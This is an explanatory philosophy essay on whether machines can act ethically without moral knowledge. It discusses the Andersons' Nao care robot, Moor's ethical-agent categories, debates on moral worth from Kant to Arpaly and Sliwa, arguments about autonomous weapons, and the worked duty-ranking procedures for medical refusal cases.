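# Can a machine act ethically without knowing that it is acting ethically?

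## The question and the different things it can mean

Machine ethics is the field of research that tries to build machines whose behaviour is ethically acceptable. One of its first working products was a robot that brings patients their medicine and reminds them to take it. If a patient refuses, the robot may accept the refusal, come back later with another reminder, or e-mail the doctor. A good nurse might do any of these, depending on the medicine and the patient. But the nurse would know that it was the right thing to do, and few people would say the same of the robot. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-2000s about how much that difference matters, and whether a machine can act ethically without knowing that it is doing so.

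### The care robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed the robot, a commercial humanoid called Nao. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes three duties that Nao has to balance: to ensure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it could cause, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, who is assumed to be a competent adult. Ethicists call these prima facie duties, which normally hold but can be overridden by a weightier duty. Reminding the patient too often or reporting a refusal too soon violates the patient's autonomy.

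The Andersons used a learning program to work out the trade-off between the duties instead of writing it by hand. They gave the program cases in which people had already settled on the right decision, and it used inductive logic to extract a principle that fits those cases. According to that principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The learning took place at the design stage, and the Andersons then coded the finished principle into the robot.

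The doctor tells Nao when a dose is due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good to expect from the medicine, and how long before the patient loses that good. From these the robot calculates how far it is satisfying or violating each duty. These levels change as time passes after a missed dose, and the robot reminds the patient once its principle ranks reminding above not reminding. It e-mails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, so it would probably report a refused heart drug but not a refused mild supplement.

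This skill is narrow, since Nao chooses among only a handful of options. The Andersons claimed only that it was, to their knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle when choosing. They also imagined a fuller version, EthEl, that would do rounds in a care home, fetch drinks, look for a nurse when a resident was in distress, and recharge when its batteries ran low. They described recharging as a duty the robot has to itself, which is the nearest thing in the design to an interest of the robot's own.

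The Andersons favour giving a robot a principle over a simpler list of instructions because programmers cannot foresee every situation. Keeping robots away from anything ethically sensitive would avoid the problem, but it would also lose much of the good they could do. A principle covers cases nobody listed, and the robot can cite it when asked for a justification. All engineers want their products to behave acceptably, as a bank wants cash machines that don't defraud its customers. According to Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, machine ethics in the narrower sense differs by trying to get acceptable behaviour through giving the machine some capacity to work through ethical problems.

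### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The usual vocabulary for such machines comes from the philosopher James Moor. He distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and revisited them for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The consequences can turn bad even if the machine stays the same. For example, a program that stored years as two digits worked through 1999 but caused trouble from 2000 on.

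An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its designers built to behave acceptably without representing any ethical principles in it. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and checks that the customer has the funds, and an aircraft's warning system alerts the pilot when the ground is too close. Moor credits such machines with "a kind of built-in virtue", but he also allows for built-in vice, as when a virus makes a computer send spam. Formosa and Ryan write in *Making Moral Machines* that the cash machine acts in ways consistent with honesty but does not act from considerations of honesty.

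An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them to decide what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. In 2009 he still considered a sophisticated real one futuristic. In 2010 the Andersons presented a very simple one, the robot Nao.

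A full ethical agent also has the features that people usually attribute to one another, namely consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor recommended that robot builders aim for explicit ethical agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious a target and implicit agents not ambitious enough.

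Moor also wrote that explicit agents can be thought of as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". An agent acts according to ethics if it does what ethical norms require, whatever the cause or motive, and from ethics if it does so because of the considerations that make the act right. Kant drew this contrast for human beings, and Moor applied it to machines that need not be conscious. He was more guarded in an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), where he wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. This qualification weakens the contrast considerably, because a well-made implicit agent might also act as if it had principles, and it is then hard to see what acting from ethics adds.

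The line is hard to draw in Nao's case. Nao is an explicit agent by Moor's definition, because it contains a principle that determines what it does. Cave and colleagues would probably agree, but their reasons fit Nao less well than they first appear to. They compare two machines. One monitors patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers insulin at a fixed threshold. Estimating the blood sugar is hard, but the ethical part of the task is trivial because there is one unambiguous rule. The other is a healthcare robot of the Andersons' type, which they say faces a significant ethical problem because it has to infer a rule for balancing a patient's health against the patient's autonomy. But in Nao's case, the learning program inferred the rule before the robot was used with any patient. At the bedside, Nao only applies that rule, though its calculation is more elaborate than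 the insulin machine's.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would probably classify Nao as an implicit agent. They hold that a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes which action scores highest is no more an ethical reasoner than a pocket calculator is. They want to classify machines by what an observer can establish about their behaviour. For them, a machine is an explicit agent only if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and nobody can be in a position to guarantee that it will always comply. Formosa and Ryan apply the term "explicit" more broadly. They include a car that swerves toward the lane with fewer pedestrians because its program tells it to maximise happiness, even though this is very similar to choosing from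 a table of numbers. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that nothing below Moor's top level is an agent at all.

The disagreement extends to newer systems. Czyszczoń (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* that most current AI applications, including self-driving cars and content filters, are implicit agents because their good behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That seems right for content filters, but it fits language models less well. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can write out moral reasoning on request even though no programmer entered the principles as rules. Moor listed training a neural network as one possible route to an explicit agent.

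### Three senses of "act ethically", five senses of "know"

The question is unclear partly because, as Cave and colleagues point out, the word "ethical" changes meaning between Moor's second and third kinds of machine. An "implicit ethical" machine behaves in line with ethics, and its opposite is an unethical machine, such as a cash machine that steals card details. An "explicit ethical" machine reasons about ethics, and its opposite is an amoral machine, such as a car that has seatbelts but does no ethical reasoning. A machine can therefore reason about ethics at length and still behave badly.

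"Acting ethically" can mean at least three things. The first is that the act is right. When Nao stops pressing a competent adult who does not want a supplement, it very plausibly does the right thing, and a doctor who read the log could confirm this without asking what went on inside the robot. The second is that the agent deserves credit for the act, which philosophers call moral worth. Someone could approve of what Nao did but give the credit to the Andersons, or to the people whose judgements trained the learning program. The third is that whatever acts is a moral agent, a being whose acts can count as its own moral conduct and which, on most views, others can hold responsible. If Nao waits too long and the patient comes to harm, the staff will have the robot repaired and look for a person to hold responsible.

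"Know" is at least as ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists what a person might have to be aware of to be responsible for an act: that they are doing it, that it is wrong (or, for praise, right), which of its features make it so, and what its consequences may be. Knowing that an act is right or wrong, called moral knowledge, differs from moral understanding, which is grasping why well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. A person who takes a trusted friend's word that an act is wrong can have the knowledge without the understanding.

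A machine can also store an ethical rule and apply it without doing anything that most people would call judging. Any of these states might or might not be conscious. Even people can hold a belief without being conscious of it at the time. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji about Tara, who is on her third gin-and-tonic. Tara believes that getting drunk is wrong, but she isn't thinking about that as she drinks. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is enough for blame, but few would deny that she has it.

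One phrase has three senses and the other has five, so the question becomes fifteen questions. In the table below, the second column shows how the care robot fares, and the last three columns give the answers before any argument is considered.

| Sense of "know" | Does the care robot have it? | Can an act be right without it? | Can an agent deserve credit without it? | Can something be a moral agent without it? |
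|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the facts of what one is doing | Partly: it tracks doses, refusals and expected harm | Yes | No | No |
| Representing an ethical rule | Yes | Yes | Probably: kind people often have no rule in mind | Disputed |
| Judging that the act is right | Disputed: it ranks reminding above not reminding | Yes | Disputed | No, on most views |
| Understanding why the act is right | Very little, if any | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
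| Being consciously aware of any of these | No sign of it | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

The last column concerns what a being is capable of over time, so a person who does something while sleepwalking is still a moral agent.

In the column for right acts, the answer is yes in every row. Nao's decision to leave the patient alone is right because the patient is competent and little is at stake, and neither fact depends on what the robot knows. Moor's watch benefits its owner without even registering that there is an appointment.

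The answer for credit differs starting with the first row, because a machine can do the right thing without knowing the facts but cannot earn credit that way. Suppose a software fault makes Nao send its e-mail at random one night, and the doctor who comes to investigate finds a patient collapsed on the floor. Sending the e-mail turned out well, but nobody would praise the robot for it, because nothing in the robot connected the e-mail with the patient's condition.

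The answers lower in the same column depend on unsettled philosophy. Nomy Arpaly argues that people can deserve praise for a right act even if they believe it is wrong, provided they care about the features that make it right. Paulina Sliwa replies that praise requires awareness that the act is right. On Sliwa's view, a robot that cannot judge its acts to be right cannot deserve praise for them. Arpaly's view doesn't rule out praise for that reason alone, but it would require Nao to care about the patient, which may be an even harder test for a robot to pass.

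The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a doubt that the table doesn't cover. In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), he argued that ethical behaviour is extremely hard to automate, because it requires "solving all of AI" and even that might not be enough. What McDermott calls an ethical reasoner, a system that works out what ethics prescribes in a case, is not yet an ethical-decision maker. An ethical-decision maker has to know what it is for its own interest to conflict with what ethics prescribes.

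## Right acts and acts that deserve credit

People may not have to meet a requirement as strict as McDermott's. Philosophers disagree about whether a person needs any moral knowledge to deserve credit for a right act, and their debate is much older than the question about machines.

### The shopkeeper and the grammarian

The standard example of a right act that earns no credit comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* reprints. A shopkeeper does not overcharge inexperienced customers. Duty requires this, so the shopkeeper's conduct "accords with duty". But where there is plenty of trade, a sensible shopkeeper charges everybody the same price because it is good for business. Kant therefore thinks that honest service gives the customers no reason to believe the shopkeeper acted from duty.

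In a commentary on the *Groundwork*, the philosopher David Velleman contrasts this businesslike shopkeeper with one who would prefer to give short change and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the reluctant shopkeeper's honesty, of the two, has moral worth. Velleman is puzzled that doing one's duty should have a special value when one doesn't want to do it. Kant also denied moral worth to the kindness of people who help others because they enjoy it. He found their kindness amiable, but he thought sympathy leads people to do their duty only when the two happen to coincide.

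In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, which raises a puzzle, since anyone who does just acts seems to be just already. He answered by comparing justice with grammar. A person can produce a correct sentence by chance, or because someone else supplied it, but is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, a person can do a just act without doing it justly. To act justly, the person must act with knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a "firm and unchangeable character". Aristotle may have meant little more by "knowledge" than knowing what one is doing, since he adds that knowledge counts for little in having the virtues, while choice and character count for everything.

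Nao, the Andersons' care robot, applies a principle that came from a learning program and the people who settled its training cases. Nao itself computes what the principle implies for each patient, so a critic who compared it to a pupil taking dictation would be a little unfair. But this would not satisfy Kant or Aristotle, who both require the agent to do the right act for the right sort of reason. Kant at least also requires the agent to recognise the act as a duty.

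### Huckleberry Finn

Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), argued that credit requires the right sort of reason but no such recognition. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent who does the right thing only by accident earns no credit for it.
2. The shopkeeper's honesty is an accident in this sense, because his reason for it (profit) has nothing to do with what makes honest pricing right.
3. So an agent earns credit by acting for the reasons that make the act right.
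4. A person can act for those reasons without believing that they are moral reasons, and even while believing that the act is wrong.
5. So an agent can earn credit without believing that the act is right.

"Accident" has an unusual meaning here, since even a reliably right act can be accidental. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand guarantees that the pursuit of profit always leads to fair prices. The shopkeeper would then be perfectly reliable but would still deserve no credit for being fair. Arpaly compares him with someone who reads *Lolita*, a superb novel, for the scandal. The reader has chosen a good book, but for reasons that are of no interest to a literary critic. If Arpaly is right, testing a machine's reliability could never show that it deserves credit.

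The claim that people can act for moral reasons without recognising them rests mainly on an example from Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck is on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he grew up with, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he can't do it. He blames this on weakness and decides he might as well give up on being good.

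Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he didn't betray Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took him to be merely soft-hearted, a boy who couldn't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit for such a reaction if it were a blind mechanism, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes. On her preferred reading, though, days of talking with Jim have led Huck to see him as a person much like himself. Huck has even apologised to him, which would have been unthinkable in the society he comes from. Huck never thinks this through, but it is why he can't betray Jim, and the fact that Jim is a person is also what makes betraying him wrong. So Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason. Arpaly says explicitly that he doesn't hold the correct moral belief even unconsciously.

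Huck is fictional, and Arpaly chooses which motives to give him. Someone who thinks that credit requires moral belief can deny that this version of Huck deserves any, and can add that being blameless for a false belief is different from being praiseworthy for acting against it. Arpaly's more ordinary example is harder to dismiss. A student waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping other students with their work. Most people would say that the student is kind but has a bad theory.

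Arpaly also argues that the desire to do right is not enough for credit. Her example is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He very much wants to kill Tamara, but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Sparing her is right, but her ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong, so Ron seems to deserve no more credit than the shopkeeper.

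On this view, an agent also deserves more credit the stronger their concern for what is in fact morally important. Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record moments of compassion for the regime's victims that he attributed to fatigue. If Goebbels, tired one evening, had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would have acted from compassion and against his own judgement, as Huck did. But his compassion was usually too weak to change what he did, and it would have moved him this time only because he was tired. He would therefore deserve less credit than Huck, whose concern for Jim is strong enough to override what he has been brought up to believe.

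Julia Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a closely related view, that an act has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that make the act right. These reasons must match in strength as well as content. For example, a nurse who reports a missed dose mostly to get a colleague into trouble, and only slightly to protect the patient, acts partly for the right reason but gives it too little weight.

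Markovits found that this account is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it produces the most happiness overall. If utilitarianism is true, someone who pulls a child out of a river for the child's sake is not acting for the reason that makes the rescue right, and so would seem to deserve no credit for it. Markovits counts this against utilitarianism. An equally strange consequence is that the self-driving car Formosa and Ryan imagine, which swerves because it is programmed to maximise happiness, would match the reason that makes its act right better than almost any human driver does.

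### Right by accident

Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King agree with Arpaly that nobody earns credit for doing right by accident, but they think Arpaly's account doesn't rule out such accidents. In an example of Barbara Herman's, a kind passer-by sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, and goes over to help. The person being helped is an art thief. The passer-by acts from sympathy, the same motive that leads to right acts on other nights. So when sympathy does lead to a right act, that seems to be partly luck, even if sympathy responds to a real reason to help.

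Sliwa's remedy is to require moral knowledge, so that an act has moral worth if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that this act is right. Knowledge excludes luck in a way that true belief doesn't, so Sliwa can explain why Ron earns no credit. Ron is right that he ought not to kill Tamara, but he doesn't know it, because he reached that belief from a false and racist premise. The drawback is that Huck earns no credit either, since he doesn't believe that he is doing right.

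Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, reaches a similar verdict by considering the nature of deliberate action, and argues that people are praiseworthy for acting rightly only if they were trying to. Trying to act rightly has three components: wanting, for its own sake, to do whatever is morally required; inquiring into what that is; and doing what one takes to be required because it is right. Similarly, someone who digs a garden for exercise and turns up a hoard of Roman coins may deserve credit for the digging, but not for an archaeological discovery.

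On Johnson King's account, Huck earns no credit for acting rightly, because he was not trying to do so. He was trying to protect Jim, however, and he could earn credit for that. Both sides can therefore admire Huck, and they disagree only about what for. Ron is a more awkward case for Johnson King, because he tries to act rightly and succeeds. She advises judging well-meaning people with false moral beliefs by assessing their motives, beliefs and acts separately. One could then condemn Ron's idea of what is right but give him a little credit for wanting to do right, though many people will feel that even a little is too much.

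Defenders of Arpaly's side can answer the museum example with the conditional reasons that Coates (2021) appeals to in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*. These reasons count in favour of an act only if some further condition holds. In the museum example, someone's struggle with a load would be a reason to help only if the load isn't stolen. A passer-by who would stop helping on noticing a broken lock is sensitive to that condition as well as to the need. When such a person helps somebody with an ordinary load, it is not an accident that the help is right, and the person doesn't need to think about rightness as such.

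It is also doubtful that anyone can remove luck completely. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a set of course notes on Arpaly's paper, distinguishes two meanings of "no accident". The phrase can mean that it is no accident that the motive produced a right act, or that it is no accident that the person did the right thing. The shopkeeper's motive fails the first standard. Even a heroic rescuer might fail the second, because the same person might have stayed at home on a worse day, but people don't usually deny the rescuer credit for that reason. The moral knowledge that Sliwa requires is open to the same kind of luck, since a person who knows that killing is wrong might instead have grown up among Ron's friends.

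The philosopher Cunningham takes a position between the two camps, that credit comes from knowing how to respond to a reason. People can know how to comfort a grieving friend without being able to state any principle, and their success comes from skill, not accident. This account is attractive in Huck's case, since he may well know how to treat Jim as a friend. Whether a machine can earn credit this way depends largely on what distinguishes skill from mere reliability, since a device like an alarm clock can be reliable without being skilled.

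### Wanting whatever is right

Part of the disagreement is about what a good person wants. Suppose Anna and Ben each spend an evening with a sick neighbour. Anna goes because the neighbour is lonely and in pain. Ben goes because it is the right thing to do. Philosophers say that Ben cares about rightness *de dicto*, which means that he wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If the neighbour's loneliness and pain make the visit right, Anna cares about rightness *de re*. She wants the thing that is in fact right, whether or not she thinks of it in moral terms.

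In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good people are like Anna. They care directly about honesty, the welfare of their families and friends, and people getting what they deserve. Ben cares about his neighbour only because caring is right, so the neighbour comes second to morality itself. Smith called this kind of motivation "a fetish or moral vice". He connected it with Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the man has had "one thought too many" if his reason for saving her is that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife.

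Johnson King says that many philosophers share Smith's reaction. Others, including Arpaly, hold the milder view that wanting to do right as such is neither good nor bad. Johnson King has several replies to both groups.

One of Johnson King's objections is that the usual examples make an unfair comparison. They compare someone who wants to do right but has false beliefs about what that involves with someone who wants to be kind or fair and has true ones, so the better informed person naturally seems to deserve more praise. But people can also be badly wrong about what is fair, just as someone who wants a tomato can pick up a persimmon by mistake. If both people know what they are doing and both act well, Johnson King sees no great difference in how much praise they deserve.

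A further reply is that the features that make acts right are not special. An act may be right because it is fair, fair because it shares out benefits on reasonable grounds, and reasonable because it gives most to those in greatest need. Rightness is at the top of this hierarchy and fairness is one step down. Johnson King sees no reason why caring about fairness should be admirable while caring about rightness is a fetish. Seen from a lower level of the hierarchy, Anna's concern can look like Ben's, because she could want to relieve loneliness, whatever that turns out to involve.

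Johnson King also points to people who don't know what to do. Someone in a difficult situation may want to do the right thing and wish they knew what it was. This seems like a good state to be in, and it is hard to describe without mentioning a desire to do right as such. A particular concern like Anna's would not be enough if it conflicted with the person's other concerns.

Together, these replies make it hard to maintain that wanting to do right is a vice. They are weaker against Arpaly's claim about credit, which requires only that someone like Huck can deserve credit without wanting to do right. Some philosophers have responded by allowing that either kind of concern can give an act moral worth. Arpaly's recent paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* describes this compromise as increasingly popular and rejects it.

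### Three robots

Suppose that three care robots are each looking after a patient who has refused a heart drug. Three hours later the missed dose has become dangerous, and each robot sends the doctor a message, which is the right thing to do. The robots are built differently:

- The timer robot sends a message three hours after any refusal, whatever the drug is.
- The responsive robot has learned to recognise when a patient is in danger and to fetch help. It has no concept of duty, or of right and wrong.
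- The rulebook robot looks up the drug in the ward's manual, finds an instruction to report a refusal after three hours, and follows it.

None of the views gives the timer robot any credit, even if the hospital chose three hours so carefully that the message always goes out at the right moment. The robot would then be like the shopkeeper in the world with the invisible hand, and the credit would belong to whoever set the timer. Its steadiness also wouldn't be what Aristotle meant by a firm character. As Arpaly points out, Aristotle denies courage to soldiers who hold their ground only because they are drunk or unable to feel fear, however dependable they are.

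The rulebook robot resembles Kant's dutiful shopkeeper in that it acts because something requires it, but what it follows is the manual, and it would follow a cruel manual just as faithfully. Arpaly describes a teacher, Steve, who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. This speaks well of Steve if he is devoted to his students, but not if he has a blind work ethic that would have made him equally punctual as the manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory. The rulebook robot is like the second Steve. In Markovits's terms, its reason for acting is that the manual says so, and that is not what makes the message right.

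The robot also falls short for philosophers who want the agent to think about rightness. Looking up what the manual requires is not inquiring into what morality requires, and the robot has no wish to do right that could lead it to question the manual. It comes slightly closer on Sliwa's account. If the robot can have beliefs at all, and if the manual is a trustworthy source on what is right, then the robot might know on good authority that reporting is right. That knowledge would not give it an understanding of why reporting is right, and it would still lack the motive that Sliwa requires.

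Kant, Sliwa and Johnson King would give the responsive robot no credit for acting rightly, because it has no idea of rightness. On Arpaly's view, it could still deserve credit, as Huck does, if it responds to the patient's danger and not just to a signal that usually goes with danger. Suppose a sensor comes loose and shows a failing pulse while the patient is chatting with a visitor. A robot that raises the alarm anyway has a blind reaction to a number, much like the reaction to big eyes. One that looks at the patient, discounts the reading and fixes the sensor is tracking the patient's condition, which is what matters morally.

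Arpaly asks for more than tracking. She takes moral concern to be a form of desire, and she names three imperfect signs of it: what a person feels, what a person notices, and how much it takes to stop the person from acting. The responsive robot might notice more than a tired nurse would, and it might try a second doctor and then a third if nobody answered. It would show no sign of feeling, but Arpaly says that concern doesn't consist in surges of emotion, so their absence doesn't rule it out. Whether the robot has moral concern depends on whether it wants the patient to be safe, and its outward behaviour is uncertain evidence of that.

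Nao falls between the responsive robot and the rulebook robot. It follows a principle that people gave it, but the principle refers to harm, benefit and autonomy, which are plausibly the features that make its choices right, and it weighs them against each other. The inputs to its calculation may match the right reasons, in content and proportion, more closely than the motives of a nurse worried about a complaint do. The obvious objection is that these are inputs to a calculation, not motives, but that leaves open what more a motive is and why Nao doesn't have one.

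Even if the responsive robot earned credit at the bedside, it would be badly equipped for some other decisions. Arpaly accepts that certain right acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for someone without sound moral principles or the ability to deliberate well. Deciding which of two wards should get the last spare ventilator is similar. One of the patients who will suffer from a bad decision may not have arrived yet, and the robot has nobody in distress to respond to.

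### Weapons without reasons

It may not matter much whether a care robot has the right motive. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued that motive matters a great deal for autonomous weapons, which would choose for themselves whom to kill. They gave two arguments against using such weapons.

Their first argument is that a computer could not have moral judgement. They hold that no list of rules can capture such judgement, because people need sensitivity and imagination to see which rule fits a case and when to make an exception. They also assume that a computer works by following formal rules, which was a more natural assumption in 2015 than it is now. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that the picture of robots as followers of pre-programmed rules is out of date, and adds that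 a robot would be of little use in war unless it could tell friend from foe as human soldiers must. Language models also handle moral cases that no programmer wrote a rule for. Even if they do it badly, this counts against the claim that machines could not do it at all.

In the other argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might one day make moral decisions as well as any human. They imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group, but who obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights correctly but cannot be moved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man, and would prefer a soldier with better motives even if the same enemies died. Purves and colleagues think this is because neither soldier acts for the right reasons. They argue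 that an autonomous weapon could not do so either. On the leading accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, or at least an attitude of treating something as a reason, and they hold that machines have none of these. They note that their argument fits Markovits's theory, on which such weapons could never perform a morally worthy act.

They think the lack of right reasons is a serious consideration against armies using autonomous weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They hope their objection does not extend to driverless cars, though they admit that any good objection to autonomous weapons may also apply to other autonomous machines.

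*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) accepts most of the argument but rejects the preference for human soldiers. According to the paper, real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will act from hatred. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, and the paper argues that this makes it morally preferable to ordinary troops, though worse than an idealised army. This reply is persuasive about the racist soldier but less so about the sociopath, who also lacks bad motives yet still makes people uneasy.

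The same paper raises the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses the reasons of its human commanders. This challenges the original argument, which oddly requires a weapon to be enough of an agent to make a choice but not enough of one to have a reason for it. Purves and colleagues accept that a landmine sophisticated enough to spare civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the sophisticated one chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. If the weapon makes no real choice, the people who deploy it do the choosing, and their reasons are the ones to examine. If it does make a choice, Purves and colleagues need an argument that it cannot have reasons. They note that Robert Sparrow, an earlier critic of such weapons, had assumed that sophisticated machines would have beliefs and desires of some sort.

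James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that there is very good reason to think the argument is unsound. Two of the argument's original proponents have since offered a different account of what is wrong with such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that using them is wrong because it disrespects the person killed. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a human life, and that a commander cannot pass this permission on to a machine.

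That version of the complaint depends on what the machine is doing to someone, and it is weak against a robot that calls a doctor. A patient whose life the call saved might be sorry to learn that the robot did not care, but would hardly say that it should not have called.

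## Does a machine that reasons from ethical principles know ethics?

Unlike a cash machine, the care robot Nao contains the ethical principle it acts on. In 2007 the Andersons argued that, because of this difference, machine ethics should aim to build explicit ethical agents like Nao. If containing the principle counts as knowing some ethics, then Nao already has part of what philosophers such as Sliwa require for moral credit.

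Their two main reasons were that a principle lets a machine justify what it does and deal with situations nobody foresaw. They later gave the same reasons for building Nao around a principle. They thought that even a machine that always gave the correct answer would lack something essential to being accepted as an ethical agent if it had no principle to appeal to. Kant similarly praised only acts done from duty. They also cited Marcello Guarini, who trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die. The network gave plausible answers to new cases, but Guarini concluded that a machine would still need principles to question and revise what its trainers had taught it.

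These are good reasons to put principles into machines, but the Andersons' two reasons mostly concern the people around the machine. A tax form also lets a clerk check how someone arrived at a figure, and it works for incomes its designers never thought of, but it doesn't know tax law. Guarini's point is more relevant to knowledge, because knowers revise their views for reasons. Nao can't do this, since the Andersons fixed its principle before it was used with patients.

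### Adding up pleasure

The Andersons began with the ethical theory that looks easiest to compute, hedonistic act utilitarianism, which measures happiness as pleasure minus displeasure and counts everyone affected equally. For each possible act, the machine takes each person affected and multiplies the intensity of their pleasure or displeasure (from +2 to −2) by how long it would last and how probable it is. Then it adds up the results:

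Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The act with the highest total is the right one. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simplified program of this kind, called Jeremy. It leaves out duration and converts a user's rough estimates of likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. Without it, the patient will probably have unpleasant but not severe complications, and the patient's daughter will have to help. The care robot can accept the refusal or remind the patient again, and another reminder might change the patient's mind. The numbers in the table are invented, and durations are in days.

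| | Accept the refusal | Remind again |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's complications | −1 × 5 × 0.8 = −4.0 | −1 × 5 × 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Daughter's extra work | −1 × 2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |
| Patient's irritation with the robot | 0 | −1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08 |
| Total | −5.6 | −3.58 |

The robot should remind the patient again, because −3.58 is higher than −5.6. The patient's religious convictions count only as irritation, which would have to last more than two and a half days to change the result.

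The Andersons think a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every option. But they reject the theory because it can permit violating a person's rights if enough other people benefit.

### Ranking duties

Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties and must use intuition to decide which takes priority when they conflict. The researchers objected that this allows people to rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and set out to find a decision procedure for one kind of medical case, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

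Each option receives a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction) for each of three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from influences such as pain, drug effects and irrational fears. With three possible levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases.

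The learning program received four of these cases with the answers ethicists would give. The table lists scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, and its last column shows the right option's scores minus the wrong option's.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
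| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, because the patient wrongly believes the cancer is gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on the face, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

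The program also received the same cases with the two options swapped, as examples of wrong answers. It started from the hypothesis that any option is better than any other, and narrowed this down until it covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It ended with four conditions. One option is better than another if the differences in its favour meet any of them:

- autonomy is at least +3
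- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2
- benefit is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2

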